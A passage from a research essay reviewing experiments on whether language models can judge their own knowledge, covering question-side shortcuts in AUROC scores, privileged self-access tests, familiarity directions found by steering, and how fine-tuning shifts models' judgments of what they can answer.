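Suppose that a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about capital cities and 20 of 100 about birth years. A predictor that recognises only the topic gives every capital-city question a high score and every birth-year question a low one. Pairing the 110 right items with the 90 wrong ones makes 9,900 pairs. The right item has the higher score in 90 × 80 = 7,200 of them and the lower score in 20 × 10 = 200. The other 2,500 are ties, which count half:

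AUROC = (7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900 = 0.85

This nearly equals the trivia result for P(IK), but the predictor can't distinguish one capital-city question from another.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call such clues question-side information and find many in common test sets. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, correctly answered 73% of the yes/no questions in one set, Mintaka, but only 40% of those with numerical answers. Flawed marking provides clues too. In another set, ParaRel, "physics" is the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that answers to questions about people's fields are often marked wrong, whatever the model knows.

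Beating chance doesn't show that a model's apparent self-knowledge comes from more than the question. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks models whether they know how to solve a problem, counts how often the reply matches the outcome, and compares the result with a random baseline. A predictor that only recognised hard topics would also beat that baseline.

### Subtracting what the question gives away

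Seo and colleagues estimate how much the question gives away with a measure they call the Approximate Question-side Effect:

1. They have Llama 3 8B answer a set of questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They train a probe to predict these marks from Llama's hidden states, taken just before it answers.
3. They feed the same questions to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million weights, which turns each question into a list of numbers. They train a second classifier to predict Llama's marks from these numbers. Its score is the question-side effect.
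4. They subtract this score from the probe's score, and treat the remainder as Llama's awareness of its own knowledge.

The encoder receives no information about Llama's hidden states, and it is too small to store many facts. The researchers assume that it can detect the topic and format of a question but not whether Llama can answer it correctly.

They tested this on ParaRel, first with the same topics in training and test, and then with different ones:

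| | Probe on Llama | Encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.06 |
| Different topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.13 |

With the same topics, the encoder achieved 84% of the probe's advantage over chance. This is good evidence that a high probe score on such a set reveals little about self-knowledge. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the difference was 0.03 with the same topics and 0.15 with different ones.

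Seo and colleagues infer from the larger differences that a probe makes more use of information about the model when topics stop being helpful. But this inference requires AUROC scores to add up, and they don't. Suppose that the question and the model's own state provide two independent signals, each following bell curves of equal width. The best combination of the two then satisfies

z(combined)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

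where z is the same bell-curve conversion as in d′. A model-specific signal with an AUROC of 0.69 by itself would raise the encoder's 0.576 to 0.703, a gain of 0.13. The same signal would raise 0.826 only to 0.856, a gain of 0.03. The difference therefore shrinks when the question is informative, even if the model-specific signal stays the same.

If the signals were independent and followed bell curves, the scores in the table would give the model-specific signal an AUROC of 0.78 with the same topics and 0.69 with different ones. The signal falls by this calculation but rises by subtraction. Real signals are unlikely to meet those assumptions, so these figures aren't reliable estimates either, but they show that even the direction of the change depends on the scale.

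The small encoder causes a different problem. It can detect that a question asks which country Hungerford is in, but its score may not reflect that Hungerford is an obscure town. A well-read outsider would know this and expect more wrong answers. Subtracting the encoder's score does not remove the effect of such knowledge, so it gets counted as self-awareness.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a stronger encoder from OpenAI, which turns a question into 3,072 numbers. They trained classifiers on trivia questions to predict whether each of six open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, would answer correctly. On new trivia questions, a classifier using the encoder slightly outperformed a probe on the model's own hidden states. The probe did better on other factual questions, by 0.10–0.22 for birth years, 0.05–0.18 for which country a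 city is in and 0.04–0.15 for Olympic medals. Neither could predict success on maths word problems.

The probe had evidently learned something more general than which trivia topics are hard. The researchers conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's abilities that the question's text lacks. But that information could be how well known a person or city is, which applies to questions about birth years as much as to trivia.

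It isn't clear whether the subtraction should remove the effect of a name's popularity. Anyone can look up how many people view a Wikipedia page, but popularity also indicates how often the name appeared in the model's training data, and the model's hidden states may reflect that exposure. The remainder will include the effect of popularity unless the outsider is well informed. Either way, a judgment based on popularity relies on cue familiarity.

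### Privileged access and the choice of outsider

In philosophy, privileged access is the special access people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice in herself but others have to infer from her expression or behaviour.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, turn this into a test for machines. A model has privileged access to an internal state if it can learn about that state more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because without it, an outsider could run the model 30 times on a question and count the right answers.

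A correct report about oneself is not enough to show direct access to one's own state. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly report that he has a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

The researchers applied the test to sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. In June 2025, they had four OpenAI and Google models write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always chose "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

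For judgments of knowledge, a suitable outsider is another language model of similar size. Kadavath and colleagues had already tried this in 2022 with two models, A and B, which had the same design and 12 billion weights each but had learned from different text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly:

| | Only A right (650 questions) | Only B right (826 questions) |
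|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| B's average P(IK) | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions it could answer, so P(IK) contained some information about the particular model. But the differences were small, even though exactly one of the two models answered each question correctly. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. The two models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863, while B predicted its own slightly better than A did (0.872 against 0.846).

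Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison with larger models and found no advantage for self-prediction. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would be right on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence, however, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting that it would always be right would have been about as accurate.

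*Masked by Consensus* identifies a more general weakness in such comparisons. Its experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2). Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so any sign in Gemma's hidden states that Gemma will succeed also predicts that Llama will. If both models can read their own memories, Gemma may predict Llama's success as well as Llama can, by using its knowledge of itself.

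The experimenters therefore trained their probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the two models' results differed. On the full sets, only Gemma's results were best predicted from its own hidden states, which were usually the best outside predictor of the other models' results too. Where results differed, each model's own hidden states were the better predictor for factual questions, but not for maths problems. The advantage on factual questions was small, about 5% of the distance from the best outside score to a perfect one. It appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and then grew.

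Even this small advantage may be exaggerated. The experimenters chose questions where the two models' results differ, so if Gemma's hidden states indicate whether Gemma will succeed, a probe that uses that information to predict Llama's success will be wrong on every question. This lowers the score that Llama's own probe is compared with. The published figures imply that the three models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these factual questions, averaged over layers. The result is better evidence that some model-specific information exists than that it is very useful for predicting individual answers.

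A model could also predict its own behaviour better than a different model does without introspecting. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its responses may fit its own behaviour best for that reason alone. They make this point about an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts did.

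They solve this by including outsiders almost identical to the model, such as copies that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. They asked 21 open models, with up to 405 billion weights, which sentences were grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. This experiment concerned grammar, and none of the studies of factual knowledge above used such close copies as outsiders.

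### Judgments that models act on

A probe may find information that the model never uses. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used games based on animal research to test whether models act on what they know about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. It has already seen how well the teammate does on similar questions. A model that can judge its own knowledge should give its teammate the questions it would get wrong, which Ackerman identified in a separate test.

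To control for information in the question itself, he removed the effects of its topic, answer type, length, share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also removed the effect of the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these controls, many of the models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, still tended to keep the questions they could answer. The effect was weak, and the highest correlation across all models and question sets was 0.3. The models' choices correlated more strongly, at up to nearly 0.5, with the uncertainty in their token probabilities. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better of its two players would have scored alone.

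Surface cues often influenced delegation at least as much as the model's own knowledge did, and models sometimes used them badly. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction.

The controls could be too weak, because topic and length don't measure how obscure a particular name is. Ackerman acknowledges that some surface cues may remain. He also didn't test whether a second model's results would predict the first model's choices equally well, so the remaining correlations don't establish privileged access.

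But controlling for a model's estimate of how many people know an answer could also remove some real self-knowledge, because that estimate may depend partly on how readily the model could produce the answer itself. People made the same mistake of judging others by themselves with anagrams whose solutions they had already read.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game is harder to win by judging how difficult a question is. The model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing the original. Several models changed their answers more often than they did when the prompt said only that their response had been lost. Ackerman tested whether they were choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise. Only three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) had results on both question sets that none of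 these strategies could explain. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Another model might also be able to guess a model's original answer, since some wrong answers are likely choices for all of them.

### Judgments that models state

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six test sets. The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard, and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

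The average judgment of all the models often predicted a model's success better than its own judgment did. On general-knowledge questions, the average judgment predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Haiku's own judgment. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.75 and 0.73. This doesn't prove that the models lack self-knowledge, because averaging cancels out the errors of individual models.

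Comparing pairs of models on the same question avoids this problem. If one model says it can answer and the other says it can't, the first should be more likely to get it right. The correlation was only 0.04 on the general-knowledge questions, and it disappeared when the two models were about equally accurate overall. But Moran and Whiting collected only one yes or no per question for this test, so they could have missed a weak signal that a graded judgment would reveal.

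In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. When models could see the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated 0.24 with what they did. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated 0.35 with the model's behaviour.

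One of the nine tests measured how often models answered correctly in different subjects. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in those scores was specific to a particular model, because the models did badly in the same subjects. Self-knowledge could therefore add almost nothing to a prediction, so failing to find it on this test is only weak evidence that models lack it.

Studies of other kinds of self-prediction have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict each other's responses to altered prompts as accurately as their own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helps to predict its later behaviour more than an explanation written by another model that gave the same answer. Neither result shows whether a model can tell that it has stored a particular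 fact.

Maths problems were an apparent exception to Moran and Whiting's findings. Differences in confidence between two models predicted which would solve a problem, even when the models were equally accurate overall. But the effect was significant only when one model in a pair had been trained to reason in writing and the other hadn't, and models with this training often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

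Moran and Whiting do not count this strategy as metacognition, because the model is using the ability it is supposed to be judging. People do the same when they base a delayed judgment of learning on an attempt at recall.

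## Does a familiar name or context make a model judge that it knows?

People who had practised 23 × 14 often chose to retrieve the answer to 23 # 14, although they had never learned it. A language model would make the equivalent mistake if it judged that it could answer a question about someone because the name was common in its training text, whether or not it had learned the answer. This could happen only if the model's hidden states carry a signal of how familiar a name is and its judgments depend on that signal.

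### Directions for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found a candidate for this signal in the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a fixed list of numbers, and researchers guess its meaning from the texts that activate it.

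They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown names. One direction responded to known names of all four kinds, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another responded to unknown names, including "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

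To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of one of them, d, to the hidden state x at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message:

new x = x + αd

With the unknown-name direction added, a method called steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

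The added direction was about twice as large as the hidden state, so steering shows what the direction can do, but not how much it normally does. In a second test that is more informative about its normal effect, the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Refusing is a control decision, which developers can encourage or discourage in training. The researchers came closer to measuring a feeling of knowing when they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. Adding the unknown-name direction made "yes" less likely relative to "no" for known names. Adding the known-name direction made "yes" only slightly more likely for unknown names, for which the model already leaned towards "yes".

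It isn't clear that these directions represent familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues classed a name as known based on the facts the model could recall about it, and a model usually recalls more facts about names that were common in its training text. The names they discarded, for which the model got only one fact right, might have helped to separate familiarity from recall.

Steering also changes retrieval. Adding the unknown-name direction made the attention heads that extract facts about a name attend less to it, and adding the known-name direction made them attend more. A steered model might therefore refuse because the name registers as unfamiliar, or because it retrieves less information about the name. Steering thus changes both of the cues that the human theories distinguish, familiarity and accessibility.

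The researchers also found a direction that depends more on the answer. They used only questions that an older 2-billion-weight Gemma model had tried to answer, and looked for activity before the answer that differed between right and wrong answers. The best direction separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active in passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation".

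### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people. They broke its activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable topic or function. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers' account of how it decides whether to answer has three steps:

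1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Declining is therefore the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features become active and suppress the other two groups. The model then answers "Basketball".

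When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. Outside the chat format, it guessed even without this intervention, continuing a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

This mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the model doesn't know the fact. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave a plausible but wrong answer, the famous paper "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the features that would have led to a refusal. When the researchers turned the "known answer" features down far enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper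 by a less famous researcher.

The Karpathy error looks like the one with 23 # 14, because recognising part of the question was apparently enough to prompt an attempted answer. But Karpathy's name also brings up deep learning and the titles of many famous papers. The "known answer" features may have responded to those titles rather than to the name. The researchers leave open whether the mechanism involves any deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a guess based on the name.

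The evidence also comes from a handful of questions, chosen because the method worked on them. The interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and one of them, activating the "unknown name" features, did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The three steps are therefore at best part of the mechanism.

### Famous names and wrong answers

A better test would choose names by how famous they are and separately check what the model knows about them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, did this with four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each group. Brzezinka gave the model questions in Polish, such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence",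 and recorded its activity at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything.

One of the two main measures was how concentrated the activity was within a feed-forward layer. If aᵢ is the activity of unit i, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

effective number of active units = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

This number is 4 if four units are equally active and the rest are inactive, and 1 if only one unit is active. At the best layer, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and at every model size.

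For the athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name and had Claude Opus 4.8 mark them. A name counted as correct only if all five answers passed:

| Size (billions of weights) | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Famous athletes correct, strict marking (of 42) | Famous athletes correct, lenient marking (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 0.98 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 10 | 24 |
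| 11 | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model's activity distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, although the model could not reliably describe any of the famous ones under strict marking. The small models mostly identified an athlete correctly and then added achievements that never happened. Strict marking somewhat undercounted correct descriptions, because it treated some answers cut off by a length limit as wrong. Among the famous athletes, neither measure reliably predicted which ones a model would describe correctly.

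An AUROC of 0.95 leaves almost no room for growth, so the table doesn't show that familiarity stops growing as models get larger. The scores are also slightly too high, because they come from the best layer and the better measure. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the search, the average score was about 0.65, not 0.5. The odd spelling of invented names can't explain the result, because famous and obscure real names separated just as well (0.96 to 1.00). Still, the study has a single author and small sets of names, and Brzezinka graded answers only for athletes, using only Claude models as judges.

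The study also recorded almost no judgments of not knowing. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the Bielik models refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it can't be the whole reason, because Google's Gemma 4 12B received the same prompts and refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. A model can therefore have a strong familiarity signal that barely affects whether it declines to answer.

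In a larger follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish names, ranging from the most to the least viewed on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. A probe trained to tell popular names from invented ones gave each name a familiarity score. Among the real names, the score rose with page views in the models trained heavily on Polish text, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, it hardly rose (0.11 at most).

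Two of the Polish models were made by training general-purpose models further on Polish text, so Brzezinka could compare each with its original. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other, as we would expect if the score reflects exposure to the names. The score also helped predict wrong answers in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B after Brzezinka controlled for page views and type of name, so it reflects more than public popularity. The extra information could be how often a name appeared in the model's training text or which facts the model had stored.

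Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction at a single layer. Steering one way raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. This extends the steering result to a 2026 model, but it is ambiguous in the same way because the intervention may also have changed what the model retrieved.

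### Changing the words around the question

With human participants, researchers could make a cue word familiar by showing it in an earlier task. The nearest equivalent for a model is to put text before the question. Fu and colleagues did this with 1,460 trivia questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer. They asked Qwen2.5-7B whether it could answer each one and measured J, its relative probability of "yes":

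| Text before the question | Average J | Share answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Related words | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Unrelated words cut J by more than two-thirds, while accuracy rose slightly. Incorrect related sentences produced the highest J of all and the lowest accuracy. If J simply followed whether the model could answer, neither result would make sense. (Related words and correct sentences are less informative, because they also helped the model to answer.)

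This resembles the human cue-familiarity experiments, but Fu and colleagues had added a set of weights to the model, which they call a feeling-of-knowing channel, and trained these weights to predict whether the model's answer would be right. They didn't run the context experiment on a model without this training, so the sensitivity to context might come from the original model or from the training. The researchers say they can't tell which.

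The training could also explain the effect of unrelated words. The channel learned to judge questions in a fixed prompt with nothing in front of them, so irrelevant words may have lowered J by making the prompt unlike the training examples. A control with familiar but irrelevant text, such as the same polite greeting before every question, would help test this.

Incorrect related sentences raise the problem of accessibility again. A false sentence about the topic makes the topic more familiar, but it may also suggest a specific wrong answer, as reading "Hickok" did for people asked about Buffalo Bill. The researchers removed text that contained the right answer, which would have left wrong answers in place. That might be why incorrect sentences raised J more than correct ones. Testing this would require false sentences about the topic that don't name a possible answer.

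Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, varied the familiarity of the context more carefully. They asked 21 open models to classify true statements as true, false or neither. They put 100 other statements before each one, either from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") or with meaningless generated names ("The city of Eustapor is located in Oklanian"). One set of generated names had roughly the same letter-pair frequencies as the fictional names, so the two differed less in spelling than in familiarity.

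The models generally abandoned more true statements after the meaningless context than after the fictional one. The meaningless context often led them to abandon more than half of the true statements they had accepted without it. This suggests that unfamiliar text can lower a model's confidence in something it knows. But the models were judging whether statements were true, not whether they could answer a question. A model might also infer from 100 nonsensical statements that the next one is probably nonsense too.

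### Tasks that look slightly different

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, argue that models judge themselves able to do a task because they have memorised something like it. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each model wrote 34 tasks in each of four fields (science, technology, engineering and medicine) and then confirmed, in reply to a second prompt, that it could do them.

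The researchers then made three altered versions of every task. Another model replaced the technical terms with others from the same field, a translation program put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a script changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 now each judged 79% of the altered tasks to be infeasible, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%.

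Even if the altered tasks are as easy as the originals, selection probably explains part of this apparently large effect of surface familiarity. The researchers asked for a task "just the right side of your feasibility boundary", where judgments are likely to vary. Suppose that a model judges such a task feasible 70% of the time, at random. Every task in the study had already been judged feasible, so if the researchers had asked again without altering anything, the model would have judged about 30% of the tasks infeasible. Changes in the other direction can't appear, because the study contains no tasks that the model first judged infeasible.

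The prompts also differed. When the models confirmed the original tasks, they had to reply with a single word, but with the altered tasks they also had to give a solution or explain why they couldn't. Kale and Nadadur didn't run the original tasks with this second prompt, so we can't tell how many judgments changed because of the prompt alone. They also don't report whether the models could solve either version. Some alterations may have made tasks impossible, for example by changing numbers that had to fit together, and a model would be right to call those tasks infeasible. The researchers checked only 10% of the alterations by hand.

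The experiment also cannot show which change mattered, because each altered task had new terms, a new language and new numbers at once. It is good evidence that these models' judgments of borderline tasks were unstable, but weak evidence that memorisation was the reason.

### An experiment that separates familiarity from accessibility

None of these studies varies a name's familiarity independently of how much the name brings to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot did something similar to separate the two in people, by combining familiar and unfamiliar topics with large and small categories of possible answers. Researchers could control both in a language model by fine-tuning it on text about invented people.

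Suppose that the question is always "In which city was this person born?" and that no training sentence gives anyone's birthplace. The right judgment is then "no" for everyone. Some sentences contain only a bare mention ("Dana Orvell also attended"). Others link the person to one of several cities for another reason ("Dana Orvell once taught in Turin"). There are four kinds of invented person:

| | Bare mentions | Mentions with a city | Total |
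|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, little comes to mind | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar, much comes to mind | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Familiar, little comes to mind | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Familiar, much comes to mind | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If the model judges by cue familiarity, J should be higher for names with 200 mentions, whether or not they have links to cities. If it judges by accessibility, J should be higher for names with links to cities, however often they appeared. A model could also use both cues in the way Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed for people, in which case the cities should matter more for familiar names. The test for this is a difference between differences:

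interaction = (familiar with cities − familiar without) − (unfamiliar with cities − unfamiliar without)

In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's human data, with large and small categories in place of the cities, it was about 10 points.

The researchers would train several copies of the model and rotate the names so that each name serves in all four roles and the wording of the question can't explain any difference. They should use the ordinary yes/no prompt, without training the model to judge, and ask for the judgment and the answer in separate contexts. They would also need some people whose birthplace the model does learn, to confirm that J can rise when it should.

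They would have to check that the training worked as intended. To measure accessibility, they could ask for the birthplace many times and count how often the model names a city linked to that person. To check that bare mentions taught the model nothing else, they could use the scoring rule from *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how many of 36 models recognise a given person. Under that rule, a model gets credit only if it states a specific true fact that it couldn't have guessed from the prompt.

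Two hundred sentences in which Dana Orvell merely attends things might teach the model that little is known about her. That would lower J for familiar names and hide an effect of familiarity. This weakness in the design is hard to remove. Varying the bare sentences would help. So would putting real facts unrelated to places, such as her favourite instrument, in the extra mentions. But the model would also retrieve those facts, so this version could separate familiarity only from the accessibility of possible answers, not from accessibility in general.

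A second experiment could avoid training. Researchers would steer a model along the known-name or unknown-name direction, as Ferrando and colleagues did, but hold the later heads' attention to the name at its original level. They would also have to confirm that the model's candidate answers stayed the same. If J still changed, familiarity would be affecting the judgment directly; if not, it would be acting through what the model retrieves.

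## Does a model's judgment follow when its stored knowledge is changed?

Researchers can change a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer, then ask the old and new versions the same yes/no question in fresh contexts. Psychologists can't do this with people, because after teaching someone a fact, they have no copy of that person who never learned it.

Suppose the change lets the model answer a question it used to get wrong. If J, its judgment that it can answer, depends on the stored fact, as in direct-access theory, J should rise. J should also rise if the accessibility theory is right, because an answer now comes to mind easily. If J depends on cue familiarity, it should rise only if the change also made the question more familiar. A rise therefore doesn't show which theory is right, but if J doesn't change, the result counts against both direct access (in the sense that experiments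 can test) and accessibility.

### Training on new answers

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on correct answers to factual questions, without training their judgments:

| Model | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 22 | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35 | 41 | 0.529 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39 | 51 | 0.739 | 0.519 |
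| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 60 | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66 | 72 | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 | 72 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 76 | 0.672 | 0.634 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the AUROC of their judgments fell in six. The falls were small except in the 3B model, and the two smallest models had almost no resolution to begin with. When the researchers then trained the judgments as well, AUROC ended above its original level in every model. They conclude that a model's judgment doesn't automatically keep up with its knowledge.

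The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Fu and colleagues don't state whether they scored the taught questions or other ones. Gains of 2 to 12 points seem too small for taught questions, since similar training in a later experiment raised accuracy on taught questions from 68% to 87%. If they scored other questions, the table shows a side effect of training, not a failure to notice new facts.

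AUROC also falls for two quite different reasons. Take 50 questions that a model can answer, each with a J of 0.8, and 50 that it can't, each with a J of 0.4. AUROC is 1. Now teach it 25 of the unknown answers and leave every J as it was. There are 75 right items and 25 wrong ones, which makes 1,875 pairs. Of these, 1,250 are in the right order and 625 are ties:

AUROC = (1,250 + 312.5) / 1,875 = 0.83

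Here AUROC fell because J was out of date, but training could also have lowered it by making J noisier for every question, including those whose answers didn't change. Researchers need to compare taught questions with untaught ones to tell these two causes apart.

### Taught and untaught questions

Fu and colleagues' main experiment allows this comparison. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the answers to 5,000 trivia questions and kept 1,000 others for testing. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the untaught questions from 67% to 55%. AUROC fell to about chance on both the taught and untaught questions, as the model came to judge almost every question answerable. Three further runs with a larger batch size gave an AUROC of about 0.63 on the untaught questions instead of 0.52, so how far AUROC falls depends on details of the training.

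The researchers also devised a gentler method. The model writes its own response, the researchers replace only the wrong answer in it, and they train the model only on that answer. This raised accuracy on the taught questions to 97% and left it almost unchanged on the others. AUROC still fell, from 0.702 to 0.575 on the taught questions and from 0.688 to 0.603 on the untaught ones. The fall on the untaught questions was about two-thirds as large as on the taught ones, although the model had almost no new knowledge there for its judgment to follow.

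The published error rates contain a more direct test. They give the share of right answers that the model had judged unanswerable (omissions) and the share of wrong answers that it had judged answerable (illusions), so we can work out how often it judged that it could answer:

share judged answerable = accuracy × (1 − omission rate) + (1 − accuracy) × illusion rate

| | Taught questions | Untaught questions |
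|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 68.0% | 67.2% |
| Correct after | 96.6% | 67.9% |
| Judged answerable before | 81.5% | 81.4% |
| Judged answerable after | 67.8% | 68.0% |

The model learned the answers to more than a quarter of the taught questions, but it became less likely to say it could answer them, and the drop was as large as for the untaught questions.

Before the update, the model said yes to 89% of the questions it got right and 65% of those it got wrong. If newly learned questions had moved from the lower rate to the higher one, the yes rate would have ended about 7 points higher for the taught set than for the untaught set. The judgments separated right from wrong answers less well after training, and using the rates after training, the expected difference is only about 3 points. Sampling error is also about 3 points either way, so the result rules out the larger difference but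 not clearly the smaller one. The result is also from a single training run, and counting only yes and no answers misses small changes in J.

Still, I put more weight on this comparison than on any of the AUROC figures. It is also hard for cue theories to explain, because training should have made the taught questions more familiar and their answers easier to retrieve. Perhaps J depends on features of a question that the training hardly changed, such as how obscure its topic is. Or the model may retrieve the new answers only when it is prompted to answer, not when it is prompted to judge whether it has an answer. Researchers could test the second possibility by looking for the new answer in the hidden states while the model processes the yes/no prompt.

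Fu and colleagues' remedy is to train the judgment on several stages of the update, but a judgment trained this way also goes out of date. They updated the model three times, training one set of judgment weights after the first update and then freezing it. Its AUROC on untaught questions fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and the share of wrong answers it judged answerable rose from 46% to 75%. Weights retrained after each update stayed near 0.80. Accuracy on these questions barely changed between updates, so the frozen weights probably did worse because the hidden states they relied on had shifted, not because they missed new facts.

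### Editing 200 facts

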